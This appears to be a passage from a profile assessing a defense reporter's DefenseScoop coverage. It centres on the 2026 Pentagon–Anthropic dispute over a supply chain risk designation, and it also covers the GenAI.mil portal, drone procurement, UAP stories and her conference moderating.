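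Emil Michael, the undersecretary of defense for research and engineering, gave the government's side to a small group of reporters on February 19. In DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CTO urges Anthropic to 'cross the Rubicon' on military AI*, he argued that Congress and federal agencies already regulated surveillance and autonomous weapons, and that no company should add its own rules. He also described attacks that a human might be too slow to stop, such as a drone swarm or a hypersonic missile. Vincent's byline on the article is unconfirmed.

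Vincent wrote DefenseScoop's February 27 story, *Experts raise questions and concerns about Pentagon's threat to blacklist Anthropic*. The Pentagon had given the company until 5:01 that afternoon to accept its terms. If it did not, the Pentagon might label it a "supply chain risk", which would force other military contractors to stop using Claude in their defense work. Vincent asked several people outside the government what that would mean.

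A former senior defense official, whom she did not name, called the threat bullying. The official also thought it made no sense for Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to treat Claude as both vital to national security and a danger to it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made the same point the day before. The official predicted bad consequences for the military, partly because Palantir would have to remove Claude from its Maven Smart System, which the armed forces use to analyze intelligence and plan operations.

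Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, explained that the law lets the defense secretary use the label only to reduce the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a national security system, and only if no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. Toh could not see how an adversary would exploit Anthropic's restrictions. He also questioned whether the Pentagon had seriously tried milder options, such as negotiating further or canceling the one contract.

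Lucas Hansen, co-founder of CivAI, a nonprofit that demonstrates AI's abilities and dangers to the public, said Anthropic could not switch off Claude's limits for one customer because it builds them into the model's training from the start. He said the company would have to pay for a second training process or make changes that affected every version of Claude.

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, was more sympathetic to the Pentagon. He said the Pentagon was free to cancel a contract and buy from someone else, but that punishing a company for its safeguards could drive other companies away from military work. His foundation had commissioned a survey of 1,976 American adults. In it, 50% called penalizing Anthropic government overreach and 35% called it necessary for national security.

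Vincent quoted no outside expert who supported the designation. She drew the Pentagon's case from its officials' statements and social media posts, and its spokespeople gave her no new comment that day. By 5:55 p.m., less than an hour after the deadline, she had added Hegseth's announcement that he was ordering the designation and giving the military up to six months to replace Claude. Toh's contribution was the most useful to readers following the story, because the argument moved to court ten days later.

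Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. It challenged one designation in a federal district court in California and the other in the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. The California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the designation before her in March and ruled it unlawful in late August. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with Anthropic after the designation, which was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

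### GenAI.mil and the move away from Claude

Vincent meanwhile reported on what the military was using instead. In December 2025, the Pentagon had opened GenAI.mil, a secure website for commercial AI models, meant for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. At first it offered only Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* that the site had added models from OpenAI and xAI. She also explained how the dispute had ended officials' plan to add Claude.

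The new models were cleared to handle sensitive but not classified information. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told Vincent that staff could set up ChatGPT to repeat routine jobs such as filling in travel forms. Her other main source asked her to call them "a War Department official" and spoke mostly in slogans, such as moving "at wartime speed". The anonymity did little for readers, since a named spokesperson could have made the same remarks. Vincent noted that only Congress can officially rename the Department of Defense, although President Trump had ordered the use of "Department of War" the year before.

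In her next article on the subject, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) reported on September 11 from a defense industry conference where Michael had spoken to her and other journalists. He said the military had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models and would finish by the end of the month. Hegseth's original six-month period had ended in late August.

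Michael also said that the Maven work had moved months earlier. He told the reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok much faster. If so, the change went far more smoothly than the former official had predicted to Vincent in February. But Michael was defending his own department's decision, and Vincent quoted no Maven user and cited no test results to confirm his account. Michael also argued that relying on a single model had been a mistake because the leading company changes so often.

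Vincent separately interviewed two anonymous officials who used GenAI.mil. One refused to see any work from their team until the staff had run it through AI at least once. The other, who was frustrated, paid for Claude at home and could use it to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil would not connect to this official's email or let them build "agents", programs that carry out a series of steps on their own. A photograph with the article showed sailors in Hawaii learning to build agents that July, so access may have differed between users.

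Vincent presented a senior official's optimism alongside a detailed complaint from someone who had tried the tools, which she had not done in her main articles on Task Force Lima.

### The former officials' brief

On September 25, the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. It found "ample support" for the designation, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. Vincent returned to the case on October 21 with *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (Vincent, 2026), to which Madison Alder of FedScoop contributed reporting.

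The day before, 17 former national security officials, diplomats and intelligence professionals had filed a 26-page brief asking the court to rehear the case "en banc", which means before its full bench of judges instead of a panel of three. Among the signers, Vincent named Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, and Susan Rice and Jake Sullivan, both former national security advisers. She called the group bipartisan and quoted its statement that many members had served in administrations of both parties. All three people she named had held those posts under Democratic presidents, so her readers would have had to open the brief to judge the group's political balance.

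The former officials made several arguments:

- Congress gave the D.C. Circuit sole authority over these designations, so the panel's decision would govern how the Pentagon could treat every defense contractor in the country.
- The security concern was a pretext. Pentagon leaders had announced the penalty on social media before they took any administrative steps or wrote a formal justification.
- The Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its leaders' public comments and policy positions and for refusing the government's demands. The former officials considered this unconstitutional and saw it as a warning to other companies.
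- The Pentagon had not explained why it needed mass domestic surveillance or how it could lawfully carry it out. Nor had it reconciled lethal autonomous weapons with the US commitment to follow international law in its military use of AI.

They concluded that the ruling would let this administration and later ones punish any company that fell out of favor.

Vincent presented these as the former officials' views and gave none of her own. She also summarized the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted lawful use and reported that its spokespeople had not commented before publication. But although she explained why 17 people thought the judges were wrong in the September ruling, she reported only the vote and left out the majority's reasons.

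Vincent also needed to explain the point about sole authority more fully, because a reader could fairly ask how a judge in San Francisco had ruled on the designation if only the D.C. Circuit could. The two cases concerned different laws. Vincent had quoted Michael on this in September, when he called the D.C. case the more important of the two, but she did not repeat the explanation in October.

### Drone buying and a wider beat

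Vincent often follows officials from one program to the next, as she did with the leaders of the Pentagon's central AI office, the CDAO. On October 6, 2026, she reported in *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team* (Vincent, 2026) that Evangelista was now running procurement in the office of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems, which buys drones and defenses against them. Evangelista had been the CDAO's acting deputy chief for acquisition and had helped found the Tradewinds Solutions Marketplace, an online platform for commercial AI and data products.

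The move mattered because Hegseth had just reorganized how the military buys and uses drones. In orders the week before, he told the office to speed up purchases and help prepare a new four-star command for autonomous warfare. Owen West took leave from running the Defense Innovation Unit to lead the office.

Vincent learned of Evangelista's role from unnamed sources and supported their account with Evangelista's own LinkedIn profile. The Pentagon did not immediately answer her questions about the job. The profile is good evidence that Evangelista held the post, but the phrase "challenging legacy buying models" is self-description, and Vincent had no interview in which to test it. The story was still useful to the companies that read DefenseScoop because it identified who would be in charge of buying drones.

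She was still following the reorganization two months later. In *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) reported on December 2 that the leaders of Project Agincourt, whose chief executive was West, had issued new instructions. In *Major changes to Pentagon's financial auditing strategy hinge on War Data Platform*, Vincent (2026) had also reported on November 16 that the department's new approach to its audits depended on a shared data system.

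Other defense technology headlines on her DefenseScoop author page, apparently from early 2026, concern the Navy's unmanned vessels, the Navy chief's enthusiasm for AI, and US Africa Command's use of technology. A later one, from around September, is about a Defense Innovation Unit plan to help startups get security clearances faster.

Vincent also covers UFOs, which the US government now calls unidentified anomalous phenomena (UAP). The Pentagon's All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office (AARO) investigates reports of them. Her story "Pentagon seeks access to vast private UFO records collection" appeared beside the one about startups on her DefenseScoop page and probably dates from about the same time. The subject overlaps with the rest of her work because it involves military sensors, classified records and congressional oversight, and it attracts readers who might not open an article about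 procurement.

She had covered it for at least a year by then. An enthusiast's personal wiki of UAP news attributes several DefenseScoop articles to her, including stories about a House hearing in September 2025 and UAP provisions in that year's defense policy bill. It also credits her with breaking the news of an invitation-only research workshop at AARO. With Alder, she reported that the White House had registered the web addresses alien.gov and aliens.gov. The wiki is a weaker source than DefenseScoop's own archive, but it gives some idea of how people who follow the subject closely regard her reporting.

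### Public appearances

The clearest record of Vincent on a public stage since she joined DefenseScoop comes from one of its publisher's own conferences. Scoop News Group's *SNG Live* advertised a morning of talks on defense innovation on June 11, 2025, at the company's conference center. The agenda listed Vincent as moderator of "Building AI Capabilities Across the Service Branches", a session of 15 minutes with two speakers:

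- Raj Dasgupta, a research scientist who worked on distributed intelligent systems at the Naval Research Laboratory.
- Jacob Glassman, a senior technical adviser to the assistant secretary of the Navy for research, development and acquisition.

Both speakers worked for the Navy, so the panel was narrower than its title suggested. Vincent's colleagues had similar roles that morning, according to Scoop News Group's agenda. Mark Pomerleau appeared with an Army intelligence official, and Jon Harper and Mikayla Easley appeared with officials who worked on drones and space. Executives from the technology companies Seekr and Rubrik also spoke.

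A moderator introduces speakers and asks questions, so the listing is evidence of Vincent's knowledge of the subject but not of her opinions about it. The listing is only a schedule, and no public recording of the session is known, so there is no way to tell what she asked or whether the panel went ahead as planned.

Vincent might also have moderated at DefenseTalks, Scoop News Group's larger defense conference. The speaker list for the December 9, 2025, event does not include her, but it may omit the journalists who moderated, since it names only one person from the company, its founder Goldy Kamali. Outside the company's events, there is no confirmed panel, podcast or broadcast from these years in which Vincent gave her own views on military AI. DefenseScoop uses an automated voice for the audio versions of many of her 2026 articles. Her known work there is almost entirely written, with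 no counterpart to her podcast work at Nextgov.
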